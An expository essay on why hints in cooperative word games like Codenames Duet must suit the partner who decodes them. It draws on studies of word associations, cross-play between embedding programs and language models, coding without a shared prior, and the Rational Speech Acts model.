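# Shared Context and Common Ground in Cooperative Communication: Why a Hint Must Suit the Partner Who Decodes It

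## Hints and decoding in cooperative guessing games

In a cooperative guessing game, one player knows which items on the table are correct but can give only a short hint. A partner, who sees the same items, has to work out the correct ones from that hint. *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues, 2023) shows how a hint can fail in Codenames Duet, a two-player word game of this kind. One player wants the other to pick FALL and DROP and offers the hint "slip", but the partner thinks of a slip of paper and picks RECEIPT and CHECK.

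Both players used a correct meaning of "slip", which can be a loss of footing or a small piece of paper. The two words the partner chose fit the paper about as well as FALL and DROP fit the loss of footing. The same hint might have worked with a different partner.

### The rules of Codenames

Duet is a variant of Codenames, a party game that Vlaada Chvátil designed and Czech Games Edition published in 2015. Two teams face a grid of 25 cards with one word on each. Nine words belong to the team that goes first and eight to the other team. Seven more are bystanders, which belong to nobody, and the last is the assassin. On each team one player, the giver, has a key showing which word is which. The giver's teammate, the guesser, sees only the words. (The publisher's names for the roles are spymaster and operative.)

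On each turn the giver says one word and the number of cards it relates to, for instance "slip, 2". The giver may not use a word still in play on the board. The guesser then chooses cards one at a time and learns after each choice what kind of card it was. If the card belongs to the guesser's team, the guesser may choose again, up to a total of one card more than the number given. A bystander or a rival's card ends the turn, and a rival's card also brings the other team one card closer to winning. A team that picks the assassin loses immediately. Otherwise, the first team to uncover all its words wins.

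A giver who plays safe by hinting at one card per turn needs nine turns to clear nine words, so a hint that links several cards can save turns. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "platform" as a hint for chair, altar and stage, which saves two turns if the guesser sees all three. The hint must also avoid suggesting any other card on the table, above all the assassin.

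In Duet, both players are on the same side and take turns as giver. In the version that Shaikh and colleagues ran online, each player's key marked nine words to find, three to avoid and 13 neutral ones. To make misunderstandings likely, the researchers used only the 100 most abstract of the game's nouns with two or more senses. The 153 players won 199 of 794 games. Some of the losses may be games that a player abandoned, so the win rate is a poor measure of how often hints failed. Players were cautious, aiming each hint at only 1.24 words on average.

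### Decodability

A target is a word that the giver wants the guesser to find with a particular hint. A hint is decodable for a guesser if that guesser is likely to recover the targets from it. Put as a probability:

D(hint, board, guesser) = the chance that this guesser, given this hint on this board, picks the targets

The board here includes the giver's choice of targets. Change any of the three arguments and the number can change. Suppose only four cards are left, the hint is "slip, 2", and two guessers have the following chances of choosing each card first. (The numbers are invented.)

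| | Guesser who thinks of stumbling | Guesser who thinks of paper |
|---|---|---|
| FALL (target) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| DROP (target) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| RECEIPT | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| CHECK | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **Chance of finding both targets** | **0.73** | **0.005** |

The last row assumes that the second choice follows the same proportions among the cards that remain. The first guesser can take FALL and then DROP, with probability 0.50 × 0.40/0.50 = 0.40, or DROP and then FALL, with probability 0.40 × 0.50/0.60 = 0.33, for a total of 0.73. The total for the second guesser is about 0.005. How good a hint "slip" is therefore depends on who is guessing.

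The guess also depends on the board. If LION and MAPLE replaced RECEIPT and CHECK, the second guesser would probably find FALL and DROP too, because no word on the board would fit the paper sense.

In Codenames, a guesser who misreads a hint may still pick one of the team's words by luck, and the team gets full credit. Shaikh and colleagues count a guess as correct only if the giver had listed that word as a target. Measuring whether a hint can be decoded requires this stricter standard.

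This probability is hard to measure with people, because each person can hear a hint for the first time only once. A machine guesser is easier to hold fixed. Deshpande and colleagues used large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and then to follow instructions, and can play Codenames from a written description of the rules and the board. They trained three small LLMs, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on simplified boards that held only targets and non-targets. They scored each hint by passing it to the same unchanging guesser, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score is the share of targets the guesser found, minus the share of non-targets it picked, minus the share of its guesses that were not on the board. On the four cards above, "slip" would earn 1 if the guesser picked FALL and DROP, and −1 if it picked RECEIPT and CHECK.

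Deshpande and colleagues value the game because its outcomes are "objectively verifiable" without human judges. But those outcomes show only how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds to a hint. If most people would understand a hint but Gemini would not, the hint gets a low score, and training makes the giver less likely to produce it.

### Why no clue is best in itself

Archibald and Brosnahan (2024), in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game*, compare the interaction between giver and guesser to the simplest game of pure coordination. Two players each choose action X or Y, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

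| | Other player chooses X | Other player chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose X** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You choose Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two players are trying to make the same choice, the only reason to choose X over Y is that the other player might choose it. Archibald and Brosnahan think of Codenames in the same way, but with a vastly larger set of actions. In their view, no clue for a given set of words is, "in a certain sense", inherently better than any other, and success depends on the two players relating words to each other in the same way.

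The qualifier matters because X and Y are empty labels, while "slip" has meanings established by centuries of use, and hardly anyone would take "violin" as a hint for FALL and DROP. Among the guessers a giver is likely to meet, some hints beat others nearly every time because those guessers share associations. Even a hint that is good for almost everyone is therefore good relative to a population. The games also differ in timing, since neither player in the coordination game sees the other's choice, whereas the guesser in Codenames hears the hint before choosing, and the two players must match in how they interpret it.

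Archibald and Brosnahan apply the comparison using programs that play by word embedding. A word embedding gives each word a position in a space of many dimensions (50 to 300 in these programs), so that related words lie close together. Two well-known embeddings, word2vec and GloVe, derive the positions from which words occur near each other in large bodies of text. A third, ConceptNet Numberbatch, also uses a database of links between concepts.

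All the programs followed the same strategy. The giver looks for a hint that lies closer to several of its team's words than to any other word on the board, and the guesser picks the cards nearest to the hint, as many as the number allows. When both use the same embedding, the guesser cannot go wrong, because the giver has already measured the same distances. When they use different ones, the nearest card for the guesser may be a card that the giver thought safely remote. These are the shares of games won, over 85,000 games per pair:

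| Giver | word2vec guesser | GloVe guesser (50 dimensions) | ConceptNet guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| GloVe (50 dimensions) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| ConceptNet | 0.76 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

It looks like the payoff table with scores above zero in place of the zeros. The givers did not model their partners, so on a fresh board the word2vec giver gave every guesser the same first hint, even though that hint worked perfectly with one guesser and unreliably with another.

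If anything, the win rates overstate how well the mixed pairs did. The programs played a version with no rival team, in which a wrong guess mostly just slows the pair down unless it hits the assassin. In the games it won, the word2vec giver needed an average of 3.87 turns with a word2vec guesser and 7.50 with the GloVe guesser. With nine words to find, 7.50 turns is only slightly better than one word per turn.

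On any single board, such a program either recovers the targets or does not, so decodability is always 0 or 1. Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, get graded probabilities by randomly shifting the hint's position in the embedding many times and counting how often each guess results. They do this separately for each type of guesser, which puts the definition above into practice.

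### Self-play and cross-play

The diagonal of the win-rate table shows self-play, in which an AI agent plays with a copy of itself. The other cells show cross-play, in which the agent plays with a different partner. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes a standard summary, which subtracts the average of the other cells from the average of the diagonal. For the nine cells above, the averages are 1.00 for self-play and 0.68 for cross-play, so the gap is 0.32. A large gap means that the agents play well mainly because their partner is a copy.

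Self-play is also the name of a training method in which an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes how agents trained this way settle on arbitrary habits that a separately trained partner cannot know. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports the same weakness. The embedding programs, however, never trained together and fail in cross-play simply because their maps of the vocabulary differ.

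LLMs from 2024 lost little or nothing by changing partners in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024). The paper scored pairs by the number of turns they took, with 25 for a loss, so lower is better. Its word2vec giver averaged 6.81 with its copy and 12.35 with a GloVe guesser. But GPT-4o as giver averaged 10.58 with its copy, 9.81 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10.50 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.17 with Llama 3.1. With 100 games per pair, the differences between these GPT-4o averages could easily be chance. None of the LLMs, in any pairing, played as well as word2vec did with its copy. The best LLM pair, two copies of OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 8.41.

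A newer test in *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game, gives a similar result. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports "preliminary evidence" that teams mixing Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini score between what each model scores with copies of itself. For Codenames itself, *MINDGAMES* (2026) covers 6,482 games between LLM agents in a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, but many agents broke the rules, so the Codenames rankings reflect the ability to follow rules as well as to give and read hints. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the size of the gap could well be different for current models.

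### Semantics and pragmatics

Two players can agree on which words go together and still misunderstand each other. Bills and colleagues distinguish two sources of failure, semantics and pragmatics. They use "semantics" to mean how words are related and how closely, such as whether "slip" is nearer to FALL or to RECEIPT. Pragmatics is what a player does with those relations, given a hint and some idea of the partner. On hearing "slip, 2", one guesser always picks two cards, while another stops after one if nothing else on the board seems close enough. Both could have the same embedding, but a giver who expects the first kind of guesser will be let down by the second.

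The LLMs that Stephenson and colleagues tested differed in this respect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave bold hints, with an average number of about two. When GPT-4o guessed for it, GPT-4o stopped short of the number on 3.7 percent of turns, and the pair lost 30 of 100 games. With Llama 3.1 guessing instead, those figures were 21.3 percent and 21 games. The difference in losses could be due to chance, but the difference in how often the guessers stopped short is clear.

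The "slip" example is harder to classify. Shaikh and colleagues use the term "pragmatic failure" for any case in which a listener misreads what a speaker meant, and they trace such failures to gaps in common ground, which is roughly what each partner takes for granted and believes the other does too. *Communicate to Play* (2024), which uses the same collection of games, likewise treats both the clue and the guess as relying on assumed common ground. By the definitions of Bills and colleagues, though, the problem is semantic if the guesser thinks only of paper, and pragmatic if both senses come to mind and the guesser has to decide which one this giver meant.

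In a program, a researcher can swap the embedding, keep the strategy the same and see which of the two caused an error. It is harder to separate a person's word associations from their strategy. Shaikh and colleagues asked players to write down a reason for every guess, but a player's reason for choosing RECEIPT may not mention whether they also considered FALL.

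## Word associations and how far they differ between partners

Before offering "slip" as a hint for FALL, a giver has to estimate how strongly the word will make the partner think of FALL. Psychologists and computer scientists measure such associations in several ways, and some of these measures predict people's clues and guesses much better than others.

### Measuring associations

The most direct way to measure word associations is a free-association task, in which participants see a cue word and write down the first word or few words that come to mind. Pooling many people's answers gives a set of norms. The simplest measure based on these norms is associative strength, the share of people who gave a particular response to a particular cue. If 30 of 100 people answer "water" to "ocean", the strength from "ocean" to "water" is 0.30. The strength from "water" to "ocean" may be much lower,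 since "water" also makes people think of taps, rain and drinks.

Kumar, Steyvers and Balota (2021), in *Semantic Memory Search and Retrieval in a Novel Cooperative Word Game*, used two collections of English word-association norms. The University of South Florida norms cover about 5,000 cues, with responses from more than 6,000 people. The newer Small World of Words covers about 12,000 cues, with responses from more than 88,000 people. Besides the strength of direct associations, Kumar and colleagues computed a "random walk" measure that also counts indirect links, so two words can score highly because both lead to a third.

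Other measures come from text. Programs that use word embeddings usually compare two words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their positions lie in the same direction from the origin and near 0 when the words have little to do with each other. Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning*, also tried a simpler count of how often an adjective occurs with a noun, corrected for how common the adjective is:

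association(noun, adjective) = P(adjective | noun) / P(adjective)

"Clean" scores highly with "slate" on this measure, probably because of the phrase "clean slate". People can also directly rate how related two words are. ConceptNet, the database of links between concepts, combines volunteers' ratings, dictionaries and other sources into a relatedness score.

All these measures average over many people or many texts, so at best they describe a typical partner.

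### Which measures predict clues and guesses

Kumar and colleagues built a simplified version of Codenames called Connector. The giver and guesser see the same 20 words, and the giver has to hint at two of them, such as EXAM and ALGEBRA, with one word. If the guesser gets the pair wrong, the giver may offer up to two more clues. The analysis covered 75 pairs of students who did not know their partners beforehand. They found 41 percent of the word pairs on the first attempt and 87 percent within three.

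To predict the guesses, the researchers took the two board words closest to the clue on each measure and compared them with the guesser's two choices. The random-walk measure from Small World of Words predicted 60 percent of the guessed words, the South Florida norms 47 to 50 percent, and the word2vec and GloVe embeddings about 40 percent. Random picks would match 10 percent. Clues were far harder to predict, because the giver could use any word. The best measure predicted the most common clue for 22 percent of the word pairs, and word2vec for 3 percent. For HAPPY and SAD, most givers said "emotion", while the embeddings tended to give words like "sorry", which fits only one of the two.

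One objection to word association norms is that using them to predict guesses comes close to predicting a behavior from itself, since free association and guessing both draw words from memory in response to a cue. This weakens norms as an explanation of how people play, but it matters less to a giver who only wants to know what a guesser will pick.

Shen and colleagues ran experiments in which 1,460 people chose words from short lists. A giver picked one of a few adjectives to point to two nouns, and a guesser picked two nouns for a given adjective. In the experiment that used the same boards for both roles, co-occurrence counts from books predicted the guessers' most common answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for word2vec, 21 percent for ConceptNet and 33 percent for chance. The counts also did best for givers, at 51 percent. In an earlier round they reached only 13 percent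 for givers, below chance, probably because nearly half of the word combinations on those boards almost never occurred in the books.

Embeddings did worse than an alternative in most of these comparisons, but the two studies do not show which alternative is best, because Shen and colleagues did not test free-association norms and Kumar and colleagues did not test co-occurrence counts. Counting neighboring words works unusually well for pairing adjectives with nouns, but real Codenames clues are often nouns.

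### The argument that the best hint depends on the partner

The case for fitting a hint to its guesser has three premises:

1. A hint succeeds only if the guesser picks the target.
2. Once the giver has spoken, the guesser's associations and beliefs decide the pick, and the giver's do not.
3. People differ enough in these associations and beliefs that the same hint on the same board leads some guessers to the target and others elsewhere.

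The conclusion is that the best hint for a given target varies with the partner.

The first premise is true by definition if success means that the partner recovers what the giver intended. A team can also score by luck, but the possibility of a lucky guess is no reason for the giver to prefer one hint to another.

The giver's associations shape the choice of hint. After that, they can affect the guess only through what the guesser believes about them. For example, a guesser who believes the giver climbs mountains may interpret "slip" as a fall, and would make the same guess even if the giver had secretly given up climbing years ago. The next section covers guessers who reason about the giver.

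### How much people differ

Whether people differ enough is an empirical matter. Givers in Connector certainly produced different clues. For each pair of words, either 31 or 44 givers offered a first clue, and on average they came up with about 18 different ones. Agreement depended heavily on the words:

| Word pair | Most common first clue | Share of givers |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPY, SAD | emotion | 80% |
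| EXAM, ALGEBRA | math | 71% |
| GOLD, SILVER | metal | 45% |
| TREE, OAK | wood | 11% |
| FEET, CHAPEL | jesus, kneel, wash, worship (tied) | 7% each |

The variety in givers' hints overstates the problem, though. For EGG and KITCHEN, some givers said "cook" and others "bake", but someone who would have said "bake" can surely guess both words from "cook". The premise needs evidence about guesses.

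Shen and colleagues used their data to calculate how often a giver and a guesser drawn at random would succeed together. On boards with five nouns, they would succeed 32 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random picks. On two later sets of boards, the rates were 43 and 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for random picks. Those boards were probably unusually hard, because the researchers had chosen ones on which rival theories made different predictions.

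Even this does not separate lasting differences between people from passing ones, since the same person might choose differently tomorrow. Tailoring a hint makes sense only if partners differ in some stable way that the giver could learn about.

Cultural Codes, a collection of Codenames Duet games by Shaikh and colleagues, can be used to test that. The games contain 7,703 turns, and most of the players filled in questionnaires on their background, personality, and moral and political views. The researchers trained small language models to predict what players did, with and without this information about both players. The table gives the named model's best result with the background information.

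| What the model predicts | Model | Without background | With background | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The giver's targets | T5 (2020) | 32.6 | 34.6 | Moral and political views |
| The clue | T5 (2020) | 23.9 | 26.5 | Moral and political views |
| The guesser's picks | T5 (2020) | 65.0 | 67.3 | Age, country, native language |
| Whether the guess will be right | RoBERTa (2019) | 57 | 67 | Personality |

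The first three rows show the percentage overlap between the predicted words and the players' actual words. The last row is an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random answers would score 50.

Knowing the players' backgrounds therefore helped, but it added only two or three points for clues and picks. Even those gains may be overstated, because each is the best result from five ways of supplying background, and some of the others made predictions worse. For example, RoBERTa's score fell from 57 to 55 when it was given only age, country and native language. The researchers put all of each giver's turns in either the training data or the test data, but the same guesser could apparently appear in both. A detailed profile might then have helped a model recognize an individual player without teaching it anything about people with that background.

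Some of the changes look like real uses of shared knowledge. For UNDERTAKER, the model without background suggested "funeral", while the model with background suggested "wrestler". The second clue helps only a guesser who has heard of the wrestler called the Undertaker. However, background made no difference to 43 of 100 sampled generated clues. In 37 of those 43 cases, both players were white or from North America, the groups that dominate the data.

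The small gains may reflect the limits of questionnaires more than a lack of difference between people. Two players of the same age, country and politics can still have had different jobs and grown up with different games and television programs, so these background questions probably capture only part of the stable difference between them. On this evidence, the third premise is true of people for some words, but these studies don't show how often a different guesser would have turned a failed hint into a success.

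### Programs and language models as partners

Differences in word associations are much easier to establish for programs than for people. The embedding programs that Archibald and Brosnahan tested never lost with a copy of themselves but often lost with other partners. The differences between programs are stable and known exactly because each program's associations are a fixed list of numbers.

LLMs lost little or nothing by changing partners in the 2024 tests by Stephenson and colleagues, possibly because they learn from much the same text and so form similar associations. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) sums up earlier research on Codenames as showing that LLMs outperform older methods. That holds when partners differ, since LLMs agree fairly well with many partners. But LLMs did not outperform a word2vec program paired with its own copy, which has exactly the same associations.

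Tests of newer models measure other things. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) uses a game like the party game Wavelength, in which the giver sees a target position between 0 and 100 on a scale, such as from cold to hot, and describes it in a phrase or sentence so that teammates can guess the number. Among five models from 2025, GPT-5 mini won 66 percent of games, GPT-5 57 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 54 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31 percent. A larger model is therefore not always the better player. However, the results are a weak guide to one-word hints because the giver can use a whole sentence.

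The Codenames contest in *MINDGAMES* also used 2025 models, but many of its 944 agents, which played three other games as well, added extra memory, structured prompts or code to a model. Their results therefore reflect much more than the model's associations. That leaves the 2024 results, from models several generations old, as evidence of how well one LLM decodes another's Codenames hints without such additions.

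Training can also pass one model's associations on to another. To train their small Qwen3 models, Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus list common and rare words for about 1,000 topics. For "ocean", the lists included "tide" and "salt" as well as "pelagic" and "halocline". When a Qwen3 model practiced guessing, it received the topic as a hint, and the words on Claude's list were the right answers. The training rewarded the small models for matching Claude's associations, just as it rewarded them for giving hints that Gemini could decode.

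### Clues that work for almost anyone

An obvious objection is that a good clue-giver doesn't need to know the partner. "Math," for example, seems a good clue for EXAM and ALGEBRA with anyone who has been to school.

On many boards, a giver gains little by tailoring the hint to the partner, because most people share a strong association that the giver can rely on. In Connector, guessers playing with a stranger found 69 percent of closely related pairs on the first attempt, compared with 32 percent of moderately related pairs and 21 percent of distant ones. Tailoring should help more with pairs like FEET and CHAPEL, where no link is obvious.

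Partners' word associations can differ without changing which hint is best. Suppose one hint works for 90 percent of climbers and 60 percent of everyone else, while another works for 50 percent of climbers and 30 percent of everyone else. The groups differ a great deal, but the first hint is better for both. The best hint varies with the partner only if the hints rank differently for different partners.

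Among programs, the best hints differed by partner on average, since a word2vec guesser did best with hints from a word2vec giver and a GloVe guesser with hints from a GloVe giver. The evidence for people is weaker. Wrestling fans and everyone else probably differ on whether "wrestler" or "funeral" is the better hint, but Shaikh and colleagues did not test the generated clues on real guessers. The safest conclusion is that the best hint differs between some partners for some targets. This should happen more often when the targets have no strong shared association.

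### The cost of not knowing what a partner expects

Outside Codenames, someone who fears a misunderstanding can simply say more. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a common prior*, worked out how much more is enough. A sender wants to convey one message from a known set using a string of 0s and 1s, and the receiver cannot reply. The sender's distribution p gives the probability of each message. The receiver has a different distribution, q. The sender does not know q, but does know that it is within a factor α of p for every message m:

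p(m)/α ≤ q(m) ≤ α·p(m)

If both had the same distribution, they could rank the messages by probability, and the sender could say "3" to mean the third most likely. That is very short, but it breaks down as soon as the two disagree about the order. The scheme of Juba and colleagues survives such disagreement. It works like this:

1. The two parties share a random dictionary. For every message it contains one string of each length: one of 1 bit, one of 2 bits, and so on. There are only two strings of 1 bit, so many messages have to share them.
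2. The sender looks up the message's 1-bit string. If the message is more than α² times as likely, under p, as every other message with that string, the sender sends it. If not, the sender tries the 2-bit string, then the 3-bit string, until one passes.
3. The receiver finds all the messages that have this string and picks the one that is most likely under q.

The sender must consider the intended message more than α² times as likely as any rival, because the receiver may consider the intended message up to α times less likely than the sender does, and a rival up to α times more likely. If p is the sender's probability and q the receiver's, then q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α·p(rival) ≥ q(rival), so the receiver still considers the intended message m more likely than the rival.

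In this small example, a colleague texts about a meeting, and α = 2, so the margin is 4. The probabilities and strings are invented.

| Message | Sender's p | Receiver's q | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has moved to 3 pm | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 01 | 110 |
| It is off | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 10 | 001 |
| It is starting now | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 11 | 010 |
| It is in another building | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 01 | 100 |

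If the meeting has moved to 3 pm, a sender who assumed that the receiver shared p would send "0", since its only other meaning, "it is off", is less likely under p. The receiver would look up "0", find "it is off" more likely, and miss the meeting. Under the scheme, "0" fails the test because 0.50 is not more than four times 0.30. The 2-bit string "01" passes because its only other meaning has probability 0.05, and the receiver decodes it correctly. Over all four messages, this dictionary needs an average of 2.05 bits, compared with 1.40 if both parties held p.

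With only four messages the scheme is pointless, since numbering them would take 2 bits each. It pays off when there are many possible messages. Juba and colleagues prove that the average length, over messages and random dictionaries, is at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits

H(p) is the entropy, the sum of p(m)·log₂(1/p(m)) over all messages, and is roughly the average number of bits needed when both parties share p. Because probabilities add up to 1, the proof can show that fewer than α²/p(m) messages are likely enough to be confused with m. Each extra bit halves the chance that a given one of these messages shares m's string, so a string slightly longer than log₂(α²/p(m)) is usually enough. With a million messages, an entropy of 5 bits and α = 4, the average length is at most 11 bits, while numbering the messages would take 20.

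Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, showed that the extra 2 log₂ α is almost unavoidable. For every error-free scheme and every sufficiently large α, some pair of distributions within a factor α requires an extra length of at least 2 log₂ α − 3 log₂ log₂ α − O(1), where O(1) is a constant. As a rough illustration, suppose there are α² possible messages and the receiver has ruled out all but α. If the sender knew which α remained, log₂ α bits would be enough to identify the right one. Without that knowledge, the sender has to distinguish the message from nearly all α², which takes twice as many bits.

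Messages can be shorter if the receiver is allowed to fail with probability ε. A length of H(p) + log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 is then enough. For α = 1,024 and a 1 percent failure rate, the extra length beyond H(p) falls from 22 bits to about 17.6. Knowing the partner could reduce it far more. Braverman and Juba point out that if the receiver can tell the sender when to stop, the extra length is essentially the relative entropy, the average of log₂(p(m)/q(m)) under p. This is never more than log₂ α, and for the meeting example it is 0.14 bits.

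All of this assumes a shared random dictionary that is independent of either party's expectations. Haramaty and Sudan (2012), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, asked what happens without it. Suppose two friends have each ranked the same N films, and no film's rank differs by more than two places. One friend wants to tell the other which film she ranked first. He knows it is among his top three, but she knows only that his top three are somewhere in her top five. With shared randomness, a fixed number of bits is enough however many films there are. Haramaty and Sudan left open whether a single fixed code could do the same.

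For the general problem, the error-free scheme has an average length of O(H(p) + log₂ α + log₂ log₂ N), meaning at most a constant multiple of that sum. The parties share a long fixed list of dictionaries instead of one random dictionary. The sender finds a dictionary in which no other plausible message has the same string as the intended message, then sends that dictionary's number along with the string. Sending the number adds the log₂ log₂ N term, which grows very slowly, from about 4.3 for a million messages to 5.3 for a trillion.

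### Ambiguity and redundancy

To communicate efficiently, people have to use short expressions for many meanings and rely on context to tell which one is meant. Juba and colleagues show that if every string had exactly one meaning, then for some message the average length would be at least log₂ N − 1 bits, where N is the number of possible messages, even when both parties were already certain of that message. With a million possible messages, that is about 19 bits. This result counts against the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that ambiguity is a sign that language is poorly designed for efficient communication.

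Messages are redundant because the sender and receiver share only part of their context. A sender who is unsure what the receiver expects has to rule out meanings that the sender's own expectations already exclude. Juba and colleagues interpret α as the breadth of the audience. A researcher writing for close colleagues can assume a small α, while one writing for several disciplines needs a larger α and longer sentences.

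*Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues, 2014) lets the dictionaries differ too, as if the two parties spelled the same words differently. This adds further redundancy, because the sender uses longer strings so that the receiver can recognize a word despite some wrong letters. If one bit in 20 differs between the dictionaries, messages become about 40 percent longer, plus a constant, and the receiver must accept a small chance of error.

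This last version is the closest to Codenames. The key is random, so neither player has much reason to expect some targets over others, and the players differ mainly in the dictionary, that is, in which words a hint can point to. But a Codenames giver can't make a hint longer than one word. The closest substitute is to aim each hint at fewer cards, which may be why the players in Cultural Codes usually aimed at a single word.

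## Reasoning about how the partner will read a hint

A hint can fail even when it describes its target perfectly, if it describes other cards just as well. A careful giver therefore considers which other cards the partner might pick. When interpreting the hint, a careful partner also considers what other hints the giver could have chosen.

### Describing a target and singling it out

*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) uses a task adapted from the board game *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong*. In that game, one player knows a hidden pair of cards and can hint at it only by marking options on menus that weren't written for those cards. In Huynh's version, the target is one object from each of two lists of ten, so there are 100 possible pairs.

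Suppose the pair is GRAPEFRUIT and FAUCET, and the menu offers six sizes. "About the size of a football" has the best possible fit, 1.00, on a measure Huynh computed from people's ratings of how big things are. But it also describes 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study's pool. "About the size of a chicken egg" has a fit of only 0.58, but it narrows the possibilities more because it describes just 231 objects.

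Each of these hints is best by its own standard. If f(hint, pair) is how well a hint fits a pair, then

best description = the hint with the highest f(hint, target)

best at singling out = the hint with the highest f(hint, target) / Σ f(hint, pair)

where Σ adds up the hint's fit to all 100 pairs. The ratio is the chance of success with a guesser who picks each pair in proportion to its fit. The egg wins by this standard because its total fit over the 100 pairs is less than 0.58 times the football's.

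The same hint is often best by both standards, so the giver does not have to choose. The best hint differed between the standards in 38 percent of the cases Huynh generated for the size menu, but in only 4 percent for a menu about whether things are man-made.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

The guesser in that ratio doesn't consider why the giver chose this hint over another. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, added this reasoning in a model that researchers now call Rational Speech Acts (RSA). The model quantifies the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners can infer more than the words literally mean if they assume that speakers follow certain rules, such as being truthful and informative.

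Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set the model out in three steps. For guessing games, they look like this:

1. A literal guesser takes the hint at face value and picks cards in proportion to how well it fits them:

   L₀(target | hint) = f(hint, target) / Σ f(hint, card)

2. A giver simulates the literal guesser and prefers hints that would lead that guesser to the target:

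   S₁(hint | target) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(target | hint) − cost(hint)])

3. A more sophisticated guesser simulates this giver and asks which target would have made the hint likely:

   L₁(target | hint) ∝ P(target) · S₁(hint | target)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. The cost covers anything that makes the giver less willing to use a hint, such as its length. P(target) is how likely the guesser considered each target before hearing the hint. The number α controls how reliably the giver picks the best hint. If α is 1 and all hints cost the same, the giver uses each hint in proportion to its chance of success with the literal guesser.

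L₀ and L₁ measure how decodable a hint is for two kinds of guesser. The same hint on the same board can be easier for one kind to decode than for the other, even if both have exactly the same associations.

### The MARS and VENUS example

Suppose MARS and VENUS are the only cards left, either could be the target, and the giver is considering two clues. "Planet" fits both cards equally well, while "chocolate" fits only MARS, which is also the name of a chocolate bar. Let α = 1 and let the two clues have equal costs.

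| | "planet" | "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal guesser picks MARS | 1/2 | 1 |
| Literal guesser picks VENUS | 1/2 | 0 |
| Giver who wants MARS says | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Giver who wants VENUS says | 1 | 0 |

For a giver who wants MARS, "chocolate" works twice as well as "planet", so this giver says it twice as often. A giver who wants VENUS can only say "planet". A guesser who knows all this and hears "planet" can calculate

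L₁(VENUS | "planet") = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

If VENUS is the target, this guesser finds it 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the literal guesser. The chance rises to 83 percent if α is 2 and to 97 percent if it is 5. But if the guesser in the 75 percent case had considered MARS three times as likely as VENUS before hearing the hint, the two cards would be equally likely after it.

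There is no gain if the guesser has never heard of the chocolate bar. To this guesser, "chocolate" fits neither card, so a giver would have to say "planet" for either one. Hearing "planet" then doesn't help the guesser choose, and the chance of finding VENUS is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. The same happens if the guesser knows the chocolate bar but believes that the giver doesn't. The inference therefore depends on common ground, because the guesser must know the bar and expect the giver to know it too.

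The result also depends on which other clues the guesser thinks of. If the guesser thinks of "goddess", which fits only VENUS, then a giver who wants VENUS would say "planet" just a third of the time, and "planet" favors neither card. In Codenames the giver can use almost any word, so the guesser can't know which alternatives the giver considered. Researchers who apply the model to such games have the same problem when they decide which alternative clues to include.

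### Reasoning further than the partner

The RSA model could continue with another giver who simulates the second guesser, and so on. Economists also study this kind of reasoning. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) describe level-k and cognitive hierarchy models as the standard way to represent players who stop after finitely many steps. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy, players instead expect a mixture of lower levels. People find long chains of reasoning hard, and one participant in the study by Halevy and colleagues complained that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

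In 2023, Bills and Archibald proposed a similar "deductive hierarchy" of Codenames programs, which Bills and colleagues summarize in their later paper. Its lowest levels are:

| Player | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Level-0 guesser | Picks the cards closest to the hint |
| Level-0 giver | Gives the hint that finds the most cards with a level-0 guesser |
| Level-1 guesser | Assumes that the hints come from a level-0 giver and works backwards to the key |
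| Level-1 giver | Gives the hint that finds the most cards with a level-1 guesser |

The embedding programs that Archibald and Brosnahan paired up are all at level 0. A level-1 guesser keeps track of every key the giver might have and discards those that don't fit the hints so far or the cards already uncovered. It skips any card that doesn't belong to the team in any remaining key, and it can use the extra guess on a card that belongs to the team in all of them. Each hint therefore conveys more, and well-matched pairs at higher levels need fewer turns to win.

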